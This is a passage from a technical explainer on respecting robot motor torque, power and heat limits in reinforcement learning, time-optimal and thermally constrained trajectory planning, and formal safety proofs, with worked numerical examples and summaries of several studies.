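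In simulation on flat ground, the method scored 683 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. A reproduction of P3O, an earlier constrained algorithm, scored 593 and exceeded the limit 8% of the time. When Chane-Sane and colleagues made every constraint hard, the policy again scored zero.

They also ran two versions on the real robot, over stairs, a slope and a platform. The version with a reward for following the commanded speed succeeded in 79% of attempts and broke the torque limit 0.5% of the time. When they turned the speed command into a constraint as well, success rose to 91% and torque violations to 1.7%. The formula counts only the worst violation at each step, so a robot already failing to follow its speed command may get no extra penalty for a smaller torque violation.

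Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest recent test in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*. They used the same termination formula to train a simulated Unitree Go2 with an arm to reach for targets under lunar gravity. They set the torque limits below what the motors can physically deliver, to reduce heat and prolong the motors' life. The table gives the share of time that 5,000 simulated robots spent over each limit.

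| Limit | With soft constraints | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Hip torque | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| Knee torque | 0.006% | 13.92% |
| Joint speed | 0% | 4.89% |
| Body speed | 11.58% | 22.66% |

The body was supposed to stay below 0.25 metres per second, and the farthest targets were 2.5 metres away in a 10-second episode. A robot that obeyed the speed limit would have had no time to spare on those targets, so breaking it gained the robot more reward than it lost. The task rarely required excess knee torque, and the same formula almost entirely prevented it. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues therefore describe soft constraints as strong preferences, not guarantees. Their figures show how often the robots exceeded a limit but not by how much. They also compared constraints only with no constraints, so a well-tuned penalty might have done as well.

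They also found a flaw in combining terminations with ordinary penalties. If the reward is r − λP, where P is mechanical power, a violation turns it into (1 − δ)(r − λP). This shrinks the penalty on power along with the reward, and power tends to be high when the torque limit is violated. At δ = 1 the penalty disappears. They instead reward low power with a term like exp(−P/μ), where μ is now a fixed power scale, so that every term is positive and a violation can only reduce the total. *SoloParkour* (2024), which trains Solo-12 on obstacle courses with the same method, keeps rewards from going negative by adding 0.5 per step for survival and setting any negative total to zero.

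### Commands that stay within range

Limiting the action space prevents a policy from issuing excessive commands, whatever the reward. Chisari and colleagues' policy can change the steering by at most 3.5 radians per second, so going from full left to full right takes at least 0.2 seconds.

This is harder for a policy that commands target angles, because the requested torque depends on the joint's position and the available torque on its speed. A designer can handle both by letting the policy command a fraction a between −1 and 1 of whatever torque the motor has at that moment:

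τ = a × τ_max(ω)

For mjlab's knee at 24 rad/s, a = 0.5 then means 5 newton-metres and a = 1 means 10. Each command produces a different torque, and none exceeds the motor's calculated limit. Braking needs its own maximum torque. The real robot has to run the same conversion, and if its battery is weaker than the formula assumes, the highest commands will still exceed what the motor can deliver.

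### Clipping and the signal it removes

With clipping, the policy can still request any torque, but the simulated joint receives only what the motor could produce. Excess torque, which previously added 0.05 to the reward per newton-metre, now adds nothing because it never reaches the joint. The hardware evidence for this method is strong, since KAIST Hound ran at 6.5 metres per second after training with clipped torque and 4.5 without it.

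The drawback of a hard constraint is that all requests beyond the limit have the same effect. If a joint can deliver at most 25 newton-metres, requests for 30, 60 and 200 produce the same motion and the same task reward, so the algorithm gets no signal about which way to adjust the command.

Joints saturate often when the controller is stiff relative to the torque limit. mjlab's knee has a stiffness of 80 newton-metres per radian, so with a 25 newton-metre cap it saturates when the target is 0.31 radians away. If a policy explores by sampling targets around the joint's current angle with a standard deviation of 0.5 radians, 53% of them will saturate a joint at rest. The humanoid in *SignBot* (2025) has a hip stiffness of 200 newton-metres per radian and a limit of 170 newton-metres, so its hip saturates at 0.85 radians, and the same exploration would saturate it 9% of the time.

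Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, argue that the problem gets worse as robots get bigger. A robot c times as large in every dimension has c³ times the mass. Holding its joints against gravity takes c⁴ times the stiffness, but its motors, with the same gearing, deliver only c³ times the torque. The distance at which a joint saturates therefore shrinks by a factor of c. Doubling the size of the robot with mjlab's knee would halve that distance to 0.16 radians, and 75% of the random targets would saturate the joint. Early random commands make a light robot's legs stutter, which soon turns into quick steps, but in a heavy robot the same commands mostly run into the torque limit.

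One position paper proposes first training a policy with a soft controller and without torque limits, speed limits, friction or delay. While this policy trains, a second network learns to predict the robot's next joint positions. A new policy then learns to imitate those predicted motions in an accurate simulator, which restores the realistic hardware model, and this policy runs on the robot. The proposal is therefore about when to impose limits. The risk is that the first policy may learn a motion that the real motors can't follow even approximately. The paper reports using the method on Apptronik's humanoid Apollo, but gives no success rates and no comparison with a policy trained under the limits from the start.

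*Tune to Learn* (2026), a study of controller gains, weakens the argument by concluding that reinforcement learning can adapt to any gains if the designer also adjusts the training settings. For example, halving the random variation in the doubled robot's targets would bring saturation back from 75% to 53%. It wouldn't help with gravity, which takes up a larger share of a bigger robot's torque whatever the settings. The study also found that stiff, heavily damped controllers transfer worse to real robots, whereas Morgenstein and colleagues assume that large robots need high gains for transfer.

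Adding limits after training and raising the gains to compensate doesn't work well either. *Energy-Efficient Arm Reaching for a Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a policy trained as if the arm followed every speed command perfectly. When its developers ran the finished policy in MuJoCo with torque limits, raising the position gain from 30 to 400 increased saturation and energy use about eightfold. They chose a gain of 50 for the real arm because higher gains did not improve the success rate.

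A policy can also come to depend on the simulator clipping its torque commands. If it commands 200 newton-metres at every take-off, the simulator reduces the command to the same value each time. On the robot, the torque will vary with the battery's voltage, and if the drive shuts down when a command is too high, the robot will stop. A command of 20 newton-metres, safely within the limit, would produce 20 both in the simulator and on the robot.

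A smoothness penalty can discourage torque requests far beyond the actuator's limit, as it did in KAIST Hound's training. *Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion* explains that the torque penalty was calculated from the clipped torque, so it was the same for a request at the limit and one far beyond it. The smoothness penalty still discouraged the larger requests because they usually require a sudden change of command. As the target speeds rose, the share of impossible requests stayed fairly low with clipping and grew without it. A controller trained without the smoothness penalty also made the real robot vibrate.

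A more direct remedy is to penalize the difference e between requested and delivered torque. When the simulator clips torque at the motor's limit, requesting more adds no reward, so the net gain from the excess is 0 − λe², which is highest at e = 0 for any positive penalty weight λ. The same quadratic penalty couldn't enforce the limit by itself, but now it needs only a small weight because clipping already enforces the limit.

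### Which method suits which limit

*Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion* leaves a comparison between clipping and explicit constraints to future work, and none of the newer studies above compares a tuned penalty, a constraint and clipping on the same robot. The choice therefore has to depend mainly on what happens to the real hardware when it reaches the limit.

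| At the limit, the hardware | Examples | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot go further | Torque-speed envelope, current cap, battery power | Clip inside the dynamics, with a small penalty on the undelivered part of the request |
| Shuts down or breaks at once | Overcurrent trip, collision with the body | Hard termination, once the policy can avoid it often enough to learn |
| Can go further for a while, at a risk | Peak foot force, torque above a chosen operating level | Soft termination or a constraint with a budget |
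| Can go further at a known cost | Energy | Reward penalty |
| Suffers from rapid changes of command | Jitter, gear reversals | Smoothness regularizer, in addition to the torque limit |
| Suffers damage that builds up slowly | Motor heat, fatigue, battery ageing | A state that carries over between episodes, or a forecast, with a price or constraint on it |

When damage builds up slowly, a penalty on the current state comes too late to guide the policy, so the best thermal rewards use the rate of heating or the predicted final temperature.

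One motor can need several rows of the table. mjlab's knee has both a motor curve and a continuous limit of 25 newton-metres. The curve belongs in the dynamics because no command can exceed it, while the continuous limit only guards against overheating. Clipping the torque at 25 newton-metres protects the motor but removes the brief peaks that a jump may need. Clipping at the curve (or at the gearbox's limit, if that is lower) and budgeting the RMS torque would keep those peaks available while discouraging the policy from using them too often.

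## Checking a planned motion against torque, power and temperature limits

An engineer can check a finished motion against the motors' limits without relying on the simulator that produced it. Whether the motion comes from a planner or a recording of a trained policy, the joint angles over time determine the torque each motor must deliver, and the engineer can compare that torque with the real limits.

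### From the motion to the torques

A simulator computes motion from torques. Inverse dynamics does the reverse:

τ = M(q)q″ + C(q, q′)q′ + g(q) + friction − Jᵀf

Here q is the vector of joint angles, M contains the inertias, C represents the torques that moving links exert on one another, and g represents gravity. The last term converts the contact forces f, such as those on the feet, into joint torques. The diagonal of M must include each rotor's inertia multiplied by the square of its gear ratio.

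In this example, a joint swings a partly counterbalanced arm. The joint's total inertia is 2.5 kg·m², including 0.5 kg·m² from the rotor. Dry friction is 5 N·m, and gravity exerts a torque of up to 10 N·m. Starting from hanging straight down, the arm accelerates to 6 rad/s in 0.2 seconds, cruises for 0.6 seconds, brakes for 0.2 seconds and holds still for 1 second. Similar movements follow without a break.

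Accelerating at 30 rad/s² takes 75 newton-metres for the inertia and 5 for friction, or 80 in total. During the cruise, friction and gravity together require about 10. When the arm brakes, friction helps by 5 but gravity pulls the arm onward with 10, so the motor again needs 80. In the final position friction carries half the gravity load, which leaves 5 for the motor. (These values round off the changes in gravity within each phase.)

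Without the rotor's inertia, the calculated torque during acceleration would be only 65 newton-metres, and the motion would wrongly pass the next test.

Noise in the recorded angles can cause the opposite mistake. Computing acceleration from three successive angles, sampled a millisecond apart, can turn angle errors of 0.0001 radians into an acceleration error of 400 rad/s², which for this joint is a torque error of 1,000 newton-metres. *Control- & Task-Aware Optimal Design of Actuation System for Legged Robots* (2023) describes a study of humanoid walking that removed joint-speed variations above 30 Hz for this reason. This filtering also flattens real torque peaks that last a few milliseconds, so a foot impact needs a separate check.

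### Testing one movement

Suppose the drive's current limit corresponds to 90 newton-metres. A simulator with only this flat cap accepts the whole movement. But the motor's voltage-limited torque falls from 120 newton-metres at rest to zero at 15 rad/s:

available torque = 120 − 8ω

At 6 rad/s, only 72 newton-metres of torque are available, but the motion needs 80. The required torque exceeds the limit from 5 rad/s onward, during the last 33 milliseconds of the acceleration, so a check that samples the motion every 50 milliseconds could miss the violation. Braking at 80 newton-metres is allowed because only the current limit applies to a braking motor.

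The slope of the motor's line also gives the winding heat. It is 15/120 = 0.125 watts per square newton-metre, so the bus power follows directly:

| Phase | Torque | Winding heat | Mechanical power | Drawn from the bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate, 0.2 s | 80 N·m | 800 W | 0 to 480 W | 800 to 1,280 W |
| Cruise, 0.6 s | 10 N·m | 13 W | 60 W | 73 W |
| Brake, 0.2 s | 80 N·m | 800 W | −480 to 0 W | 320 to 800 W |
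| Hold, 1 s | 5 N·m | 3 W | 0 W | 3 W |

The engineer adds up this power for all joints at each instant and then corrects the voltage. Chignoli, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *The MIT Humanoid Robot*, compute the voltage under load as

V = ½(V₀ + √(V₀² − 4PR))

where V₀ is the voltage without load, P the total power and R the battery's resistance. With the earlier 48-volt pack and its 0.133 ohms, a draw of 1,280 watts lowers the voltage to 44.1 volts and the joint's limit at 6 rad/s from 72 to 62 newton-metres. If two such joints accelerate together, the limit drops to 50. Above 4,330 watts the square root has no real value, because the battery can't deliver that much power at any voltage.

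The RMS torque over the two-second cycle is

√((0.2 × 80² + 0.6 × 10² + 0.2 × 80² + 1 × 5²)/2) = 36.4 newton-metres

which exceeds the motor's continuous rating of 30. These figures are realistic for a leg motor. The largest actuator in *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) has a peak torque of 81.1 newton-metres and a sustained torque of 34.2, so it would also overheat if it repeated this cycle indefinitely.

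If a constant 30 newton-metres would eventually warm the winding to its limit, 80°C above the surroundings, this cycle would eventually warm it by 80 × (36.4/30)² = 118°C, because heat grows with the square of torque. The rise would be larger still once the hot winding's resistance increased. With a thermal time constant of 20 minutes, a motor that starts cold reaches its limit after about 23 minutes. A robot that repeats the movement for only five minutes can therefore exceed the RMS limit, if it starts cold and has time to cool afterwards. Motors packed closely together require a thermal network instead of this one-motor estimate.

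A longer hold would lower the RMS torque. With a hold of h seconds, the rating requires

(2,620 + 25h)/(1 + h) ≤ 900

so the hold has to last about 2 seconds. If vibration keeps friction from carrying its share of the load, the motor has to hold 10 newton-metres and needs 2.15 seconds. Walking robots have fewer chances to rest. *Thermal Recovery of Multi-Limbed Robots with Electric Actuators* points out that a humanoid has to exert effort just to balance, and it searches for the standing poses that heat the motors least.

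### Margins for load and voltage

The calculation so far assumes a known load and a full battery. If the supply voltage is 10% lower, the motor's line becomes 108 − 8ω, which leaves 60 newton-metres at 6 rad/s. If the inertia is also 10% higher, the acceleration requires 88 newton-metres, so the shortfall grows from 8 newton-metres to 28. The higher inertia also raises the RMS torque to 39.7 newton-metres, but the lower voltage doesn't affect it, so using one safety factor for everything would be misleading.

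Tao and colleagues build a voltage margin into the motor model by limiting it to 95% of the available voltage. That suits a robot with a fairly steady supply. For a robot that carries parcels, uncertainty in the load probably matters more, and the engineer should repeat the whole check with the heaviest load and lowest battery charge expected in use.

### Slowing the motion down

The simplest repair is to follow the same path more slowly. If the movement takes k times as long, speeds fall by a factor of k and accelerations by k², while gravity and dry friction stay the same. At the end of the acceleration, the example joint has to satisfy

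75/k² + 5 ≤ 120 − 48/k

which holds from k = 1.04. A slowdown of 4% is therefore enough for the torque-speed limit, but the RMS torque is still 34 newton-metres. At k = 1.13 the motion meets both limits. With 10% more inertia and 10% less voltage, k has to be about 1.2.

Guilbert, Wieber and Joly (2006), in *Optimal Trajectory Generation for Manipulator Robots under Thermal Constraints*, automate this step to find a starting point for their optimizer. Their program finds the motion's duration by bisection, increasing it if the motion breaks any limit and decreasing it otherwise.

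Slowing the move by 13% gives a cycle of 2.13 seconds, while resting for longer gives a cycle of almost 3 seconds. The slower move has the shorter cycle because accelerating more gently reduces the heat produced, whereas resting only spreads the same heat over more time. Similarly, De, Lynch and colleagues proved that continuous operation is thermally better than intermittent operation for a robot climbing vertically.

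Slowing a planned motion does not help if resisting gravity alone takes more than the motor's continuous torque. A jump also cannot be slowed down, because a robot in the air falls at the same rate however slowly its joints move.

### The fastest timing along a path

Slowing the whole motion uniformly wastes time because it also slows the parts that were within the limits. Time-optimal path parameterization keeps the path and chooses a speed for each point along it. James Bobrow, Steven Dubowsky and James Gibson published an early method in 1985.

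Let s be the distance along the path, u its acceleration s″, and x the square of its speed s′. The chain rule gives

q″ = (dq/ds)u + (d²q/ds²)x

Substituting this into the inverse dynamics gives each joint's torque, apart from speed-dependent friction, as

τ = a(s)u + b(s)x + c(s)

At each point on the path, a, b and c are fixed numbers, so a torque limit is a linear constraint on u and x. The problem therefore has two unknowns per point, even for a robot with many joints.

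The early methods alternate between the greatest possible acceleration and deceleration, and have to find the points where one changes to the other. Finding them is difficult and a common cause of failure. Pham and Pham (2017), in *A New Approach to Time-Optimal Path Parameterization based on Reachability Analysis*, avoid the search with an algorithm called TOPP-RA. It divides the path into short steps of length Δ, over which

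x_next = x + 2Δu

The algorithm first works backward from the end of the path and finds the range of speeds at each point from which the robot can still finish within its limits. It then works forward and, at each point, chooses the largest acceleration that keeps the speed at the next point within that point's range.

The example joint can brake at 34 rad/s² with its full 90 newton-metres. If the steps are 0.1 radians long, x can be at most 2 × 0.1 × 34 = 6.8 one step before the end, which corresponds to a speed of 2.6 rad/s. Two steps before the end, the speed limit is 3.7 rad/s. On the forward pass, the joint accelerates as hard as it can until it reaches the limit, then follows the limit down to a stop.

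For a path with 500 steps and 30 limits, TOPP-RA took 30 milliseconds, compared with 455 for an implementation of the older approach. TOPP-RA solved every test problem, while the older program began to fail at around 40 limits. Pham and Pham also retimed a swaying motion for a simulated 50-joint legged robot, with torque and ground-friction limits, in 0.45 seconds instead of 4.5.

KUKA's industrial robot arms already use motion planning that keeps motor and gearbox torques within limits. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) developed the algorithms and reports in *Optimal Motion Planning* that they made the arms up to 30% faster. DLR has not published the algorithms, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from the torque limits.

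#### An optimum without reserves

The fastest timing reaches at least one limit at almost every instant. If every limit had room to spare over some stretch, the robot could go slightly faster there and arrive sooner. This is a kind of bang-bang control, and it leaves no margin for a heavier load or a weaker battery. Pham and Pham describe a robust version that requires each limit to hold for every value in a given range of masses or friction coefficients, at some loss of speed.

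The algorithm also enforces the limits only at its grid points, so the motion can violate them in between. In the basic version, these violations shrink in proportion to the grid spacing. In a variant with more constraints, they shrink with the square of the spacing. The engineer should therefore check the finished motion on a finer grid than the planner used.

A more serious problem for this example is the torque-speed line. TOPP-RA needs convex limits, meaning that any mixture of two allowed pairs of u and x is also allowed. Pham and Pham note that viscous friction breaks this condition. The motor's line does so for the same reason, since it depends on speed and therefore on √x:

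τ ≤ 120 − 8√x

The curve bends upward, so a straight line that touches it lies below it everywhere else. Touching it at 6 rad/s gives

τ ≤ 96 − (2/3)x

This limit is linear in x and never allows more torque than the motor can deliver. It is exact at 6 rad/s but allows only 42 newton-metres at 9 rad/s, where the motor can deliver 48. A planner can run once, adjust the limit to be exact at the speeds it found, and run again.

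### Why heat doesn't fit this method

The speed at that moment alone determines whether 80 newton-metres exceeds the torque-speed envelope, but whether it overheats the motor depends on the torque during the rest of the cycle, including the hold afterwards. A temperature limit therefore doesn't give a fixed set of allowed values of u and x at each point, and TOPP-RA's two passes no longer work. Adding accumulated heat and elapsed time as variables would make the problem solvable step by step again, but the algorithm would have to track combinations of speed, heat and time instead of a range of speeds.

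In the example, the fastest movement is the worst choice once heat is taken into account. The table gives the cycle times that meet the 30 newton-metre rating, assuming the task requires a hold of at least 1 second.

| Movement | Time to move | Hold | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest within the torque-speed envelope | 0.79 s | 4.57 s | 5.35 s |
| Original (breaks the envelope) | 1.00 s | 1.97 s | 2.97 s |
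| Original, slowed by 13% | 1.13 s | 1.00 s | 2.13 s |
| Parabolic speed profile | 1.08 s | 1.00 s | 2.08 s |

The fastest movement peaks at 10.9 rad/s and has an RMS torque of 51 newton-metres with a one-second hold. The parabolic profile in the last row comes from optimizing for heat. Guilbert, Wieber and Joly derived the best speed profile for a single horizontal axis with a temperature limit and no torque limit:

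q‴ − rq′ = constant

The number r depends on viscous friction and on the heat that grows with speed. If both are negligible, r is zero and the speed follows a parabola, so the torque changes steadily instead of jumping between extremes. Moving the example's inertia through 4.8 radians in 1 second then takes 23% less squared torque than the original profile of constant acceleration, cruise and braking.

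### Planning with a temperature limit

Guilbert, Joly and Wieber (2008), in *Optimization of complex robot applications under real physical limitations*, tested this idea on the Stäubli RX90, a six-joint industrial arm. Its motors can take more than five hours to reach a steady temperature, so the researchers needed a model to predict that temperature for each motion. They fitted the model to data from 100 motions, each repeated for six hours. It predicts the steady temperature from the average squared torque and average squared speed, with a mean error of 5%.

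For a 4.52-radian swing of one axis with a limit of 100°C, the exact minimum time was 1.38 seconds. The numerical planner found a motion of 1.35 seconds, which is too short, because its coarse time steps slightly underestimated the heating. On the real arm, the temperature after six hours was still within 3% of the limit.

They then compared cycle times, including a half-second pause for the swing:

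| Task | Manufacturer's settings | Ordinary profile, tuned to the temperature limit | Optimal profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-axis swing | 7.91 s | 3.76 s | 3.68 s |
| Pick and place | 6.52 s | 3.89 s | 3.72 s |

Most of the improvement came from using the real temperature limit instead of conservative default settings. The optimal profile saved only another 2% and 4%, less than the 5 to 10% in the paper's abstract. An engineer with a working thermal model can therefore reasonably stop after tuning an ordinary profile, unless the robot will repeat the task for months.

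The tuning used torques and speeds measured on the robot, because delays from other machines in a factory are hard to predict. Tuning the pick-and-place task took 600 cycles and half an hour. When the arm carried 6 kilograms, the same procedure produced a slower cycle of 4.66 seconds without needing the load as an input.

A motion that doesn't repeat has no steady temperature to predict. Trujillo and Cutkosky (2009), in *Thermally constrained motor operation for a climbing robot*, instead estimate the present winding temperature from the motor's case temperature and current. Their controller then makes the robot climb as fast as the winding's temperature limit allows, without fixed, conservative limits on current. Shah, Havoutis and Righetti, in *Pushing Robots to their Limits*, propose replacing fixed torque limits with heat constraints for legged robots, so that the motors can work harder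 for short periods. The supply voltage and the gearbox also limit torque, although Shah and colleagues argue that only winding heat truly does. The example motion would still fail at 6 rad/s with a cold motor.

More recently, *Time-Optimal Trajectory Generation with Multi-level Continuous Kinodynamics Constraints* (Liu, Liu and Leu, 2025) combined both kinds of limit in one planner. The planner limits peak torque at every instant, and average torque over the whole motion and over any two-second window. With these limits, the problem no longer splits into small problems for each point, so the planner solves one large nonlinear problem, usually in less than a second.

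In a simulated package-sorting task, TOPP-RA's motion took 4.47 seconds. One joint stayed within its peak torque limit of 1,036 newton-metres, but its continuous torque reached 382 newton-metres, above the limit of 288.4. The new planner reduced the continuous torque to 288 newton-metres with a motion only 7% longer.

But these continuous values may not be RMS torques. The paper also reports 496 newton-metres for the worst two-second window, and two seconds at that RMS torque would produce more heat than the entire motion at an RMS torque of 288 newton-metres. Several of the printed formulas divide by time outside the square root instead of inside it. If the program does the same, the true RMS torque of the "compliant" motion is about 631 newton-metres. Shortened windows at the end of the motion could also explain the mismatch. Anyone who uses the method should recompute the RMS torque from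 the finished motion.

### Torque limits in a planned backflip

Because nobody can slow down the flight phase of a jump, its planner needs the motor limits from the start. Chignoli and colleagues built such a planner for the MIT Humanoid, a 21-kilogram robot that was still being designed. The full inverse dynamics would have made planning slow, so they kept only the largest term, the contact forces:

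τ ≈ −Jᵀf

They simplified this further by treating the effect of some joint angles as linear, and then limited the torque with a straight-line approximation of the motor's torque-speed curve. A planner without these limits produced a half-turn jump that needed more torque than the motors could supply, while the new planner kept the jump within the limits. Across five acrobatic motions, the limits increased planning time by an average of 28%. A backflip took 8.8 seconds to plan instead of 6.5.

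The approximation leaves out the torque needed to accelerate the legs, so the plan alone can't show that the motors are strong enough. Chignoli and colleagues therefore ran each motion in a detailed simulation with rotor inertia, the measured torque-speed curve and battery sag. The torques in a simulated front flip "virtually never" exceeded the limits. The team had no finished robot on which to test the result.

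### When feedback changes the motion

A check of the planned motion assumes that the robot follows the plan exactly. On a real robot, a feedback controller adds torque whenever a joint deviates from the plan. With a stiffness of 200 newton-metres per radian, an error of 0.05 radians adds 10 newton-metres, which an inverse dynamics calculation based on the plan doesn't include.

Whether this matters depends on how much torque the plan leaves unused. In the original example, the motor's limit makes the joint reach 5.95 rad/s instead of 6. The cruise needs only 10 of the 72 newton-metres available, so feedback can easily correct the difference. A time-optimal motion leaves no torque unused. If the joint falls behind while the motor is already at its limit, the error keeps growing until the plan requires less torque. Planning to 80 or 90% of the envelope leaves some torque for corrections.

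Feedback corrections also heat the motor. Suppose the planned RMS torque is 30 newton-metres, and corrections for noise and vibration add a ripple with an RMS of 15. If the ripple is uncorrelated with the planned torque, the total RMS torque is √(30² + 15²) = 33.5 newton-metres, and the motor's temperature rises 25% more than predicted. Guilbert and colleagues measured torque oscillations on the Stäubli arm that their model had not predicted. The arm vibrated because its acceleration changed suddenly at the start and end of the motion. The engineer should therefore repeat the RMS calculation with torques logged on the robot.

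A learned policy may have no plan to check, and a recorded episode covers only one load, one floor and one sequence of disturbances. A push can make the robot take a quick recovery step that needs far more torque than anything in the recording. Retiming the recording doesn't fix the policy, which will set its own timing on the next run. The engineer can command a lower speed or retrain the policy with the limits in place, then re-run it with varied loads, weak batteries and pushes. Each run needs its own check, and the worst run matters more than the average.

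## What a safety proof covers when the simulator omits hardware limits

A safety proof is a mathematical argument that a machine, as modeled by a set of equations, never does a particular harmful thing, such as hitting a person. It covers every motion the equations allow, whereas the checks in the previous section cover one motion at a time. But according to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), a proof implies that the real machine is safe only to the extent that the model is adequate. If the model has no motor limits, whether a proof still applies to the robot depends on what the proof claims.

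### Claims about every torque and claims about ability

A simulator that omits a joint's torque limit allows every torque the real joint can produce, plus some it can't. A proof that no torque allowed in the simulator leads to a collision therefore covers all the real joint's torques too. A proof that the controller can always stop in time may not carry over to the real robot, because the torque that stops the simulated robot may be one the real joint can't produce.

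| Claim | Simulator allows too much torque | Simulator allows too little torque |
|---|---|---|
| No admissible torque leads to a collision | Still holds | May fail |
| The controller can always stop in time | May fail | Still holds |

The table applies only if the equations are otherwise correct. A team that wants to prove both claims should therefore use a generous torque limit for one and a pessimistic limit for the other.

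The two claims can also need different methods. An engineer can compute forward, from the starting states to every state the robot can reach, or backward, from the collision to the states that lead to it. Mitchell concludes in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* that either direction works if the input is treated as the worst case. If it is treated as the best case, only the backward reach tube, the set of states that lead to a collision at any time within a given period, always gives correct results.

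A torque limit that is too high makes it harder to prove a claim about every allowed torque. For example, a joint with an inertia of 2.7 kg·m² might be turning at 6 rad/s. With a constant cap of 90 newton-metres, it can turn up to 1.62 radians in the next 0.18 seconds. With the motor from the previous section, whose driving torque falls by 8 newton-metres for each rad/s, it can turn only 1.44 radians. If there is an obstacle at 1.5 radians, a proof that the joint won't hit it in that time fails in the simpler simulator, although the real joint can't reach it.

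Heat, voltage sag and delay don't invalidate a proof that covers every allowed torque, because a weaker or later torque is still an allowed one. Friction can invalidate it, because if the motor brakes with 90 newton-metres and friction adds 5, the joint slows down faster than it could in a frictionless simulator that caps torque at 90. Backlash is also a problem, because the link moves without the rotor's inertia while it is inside the gap.

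### A stop that takes twice the distance

Suppose someone proves that the same joint, turning at 6 rad/s, can always stop within 0.6 radians. Its kinetic energy is ½ × 2.7 × 6² = 48.6 joules. Ignoring gravity and friction, a constant braking torque of 90 newton-metres stops it within 48.6/90 = 0.54 radians, so the claim is true in the simulator. If heat has reduced the real motor's maximum torque to 45 newton-metres, the joint needs 1.08 radians to stop and is still turning at 4 rad/s when it passes 0.6 radians.

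Adding the torque-speed line wouldn't have revealed this, because back-EMF limits torque much more in driving than in braking, and at 6 rad/s the cool motor can still brake with the full 90 newton-metres. The limits that matter for stopping are the drive's current, the motor's temperature and how much power from braking the supply can handle.

During braking, the supply can fail to deliver the power a joint needs or to absorb the power it returns. With the winding from the previous section, braking at 90 newton-metres produces about 1,010 watts of heat, while the slowing joint provides at most 540. The supply has to deliver the rest, so a power cut during the stop could remove most of the braking torque. If the joint lost its motor torque completely and had only 5 newton-metres of friction to stop it, it would coast for 9.7 radians, about one and a half turns. A faster joint with less winding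 heat can return power to the supply instead. The example joint in the section on power returns 1,280 watts when it brakes at 44.4 rad/s, and if nothing can absorb that power, the bus voltage rises until the electronics may shut down.

Feedback refinement is a formal condition for carrying a controller over from a simple model to a real system. As defined in *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017), it requires first that every input available in the model is also available in the matching state of the real system, and second that every move the real system can then make also appears in the model. mjlab's example knee breaks the first requirement at 24 rad/s, where an ideal source delivers 40 newton-metres and the motor only 10. Treating the requested torque as the input satisfies the first requirement, since the software can request any torque,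 but breaks the second, because the real knee then accelerates at a quarter of the predicted rate.

### When the proof covers one policy

A missing limit can invalidate a proof that covers a particular policy rather than every torque, even if the proof claims only that the robot never collides. When the motor delivers less torque than the policy requests, the joint falls behind its simulated motion. The policy then observes a state that it wouldn't have reached in the simulator and responds with a different command.

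Suppose an arm moves its hand past a post by turning the shoulder and elbow together. In the earlier example of a tenth-of-a-second push, a joint with an ideal source turned 1 radian and the real one turned 0.78. If this happens at the shoulder while the elbow moves as planned, a hand half a metre from the shoulder ends up about 11 centimetres from its intended position, possibly at the post. A proof about every torque the simulator allows would include this path, because both motors stayed within those torques, but a proof about the policy in the simulator includes only the path on which both joints move as planned.

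### Collision rates in a permissive driving simulator

Most learned policies come with test scores instead of proofs, and missing limits can inflate those scores too. *Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues, September 2026) examined this in PufferDrive, a simulator that replays traffic scenes from Waymo's driving data. Every tenth of a second, the policy chooses one of 7 accelerations and one of 13 steering rates. It can switch from full braking to full throttle in a single step.

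The policies learned to avoid collisions by swerving and braking abruptly at the last second. Rothenhäusler and colleagues compared these manoeuvres with limits on acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) taken from the extremes of observed human driving. The unconstrained policies exceeded the limits in more than a quarter of their steps, and the worst jerk was about 46 times the limit. The researchers conclude that the collision rate partly measured how permissive the simulator was, and that it gave the policies credit for evasions that no vehicle kept within comfort limits would reproduce.

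They then trained policies that couldn't exceed the limits. The allowed steering angle shrinks roughly with the square of speed, so a fixed set of steering commands suits only some speeds. At high speed, clipping makes many of the commands identical. The adaptive method calculates the range of allowed accelerations and steering rates at each step and spreads the 7 × 13 choices across it. The middle choice repeats the previous action if that is still allowed. This is similar to letting a policy command a fraction of the torque available at the current speed.

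The table gives the share of vehicles in 10,000 held-out scenes, averaged over three training runs. The "normal" limits are tighter and reflect what seated passengers find comfortable.

| Limits | Method | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fixed commands | 98.74% | 0.48% | 0.25% |
| Aggressive human driving | Clipped | 96.77% | 1.68% | 0.80% |
| Aggressive human driving | Adaptive | 96.89% | 1.65% | 0.71% |
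| Normal | Clipped | 92.51% | 2.12% | 1.22% |
| Normal | Adaptive | 92.73% | 2.27% | 1.15% |

Enforcing the limits more than tripled the collision rate, so much of the original safety score depended on manoeuvres outside them. Rothenhäusler and colleagues write that enforcing the limits does little harm to performance, which is true of the share of vehicles that reach their goal. The choice between clipping and adaptive commands had a much smaller effect than enforcing the limits, and under the normal limits the clipped policy had fewer collisions than the adaptive one.

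These are limits on comfort, and a real car can exceed them, so the study doesn't show that the swerves were physically impossible. In an emergency, most passengers would prefer a violent swerve to a crash. The study also compares separately trained policies. If a real vehicle restricted the unconstrained policy's commands after training, that policy might collide more than 1.65% of the time, because it never learned to brake early.

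### Making the model contain the recorded behaviour

*Reachset Conformance of Forward Dynamic Models for the Formal Analysis of Robots* (Liu and Althoff, 2018) points out that no model matches a robot exactly, however accurate it is. Models used in safety proofs therefore often predict a range of motions instead of a single one. The proof applies to the robot if that range always contains the robot's actual motion.

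Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues (2016), in *Reachset Conformance Testing of Hybrid Automata*, define this relation, called reachset conformance, as follows. For every sequence of commands u and every time t,

Reach_t(robot, u) ⊆ Reach_t(model, u)

where Reach_t is the set of all outputs, such as joint angles, that are possible at time t. If the model's set doesn't touch the obstacle, the robot's set can't touch it either. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) calls the relation both necessary and sufficient for carrying over safety properties of this kind.

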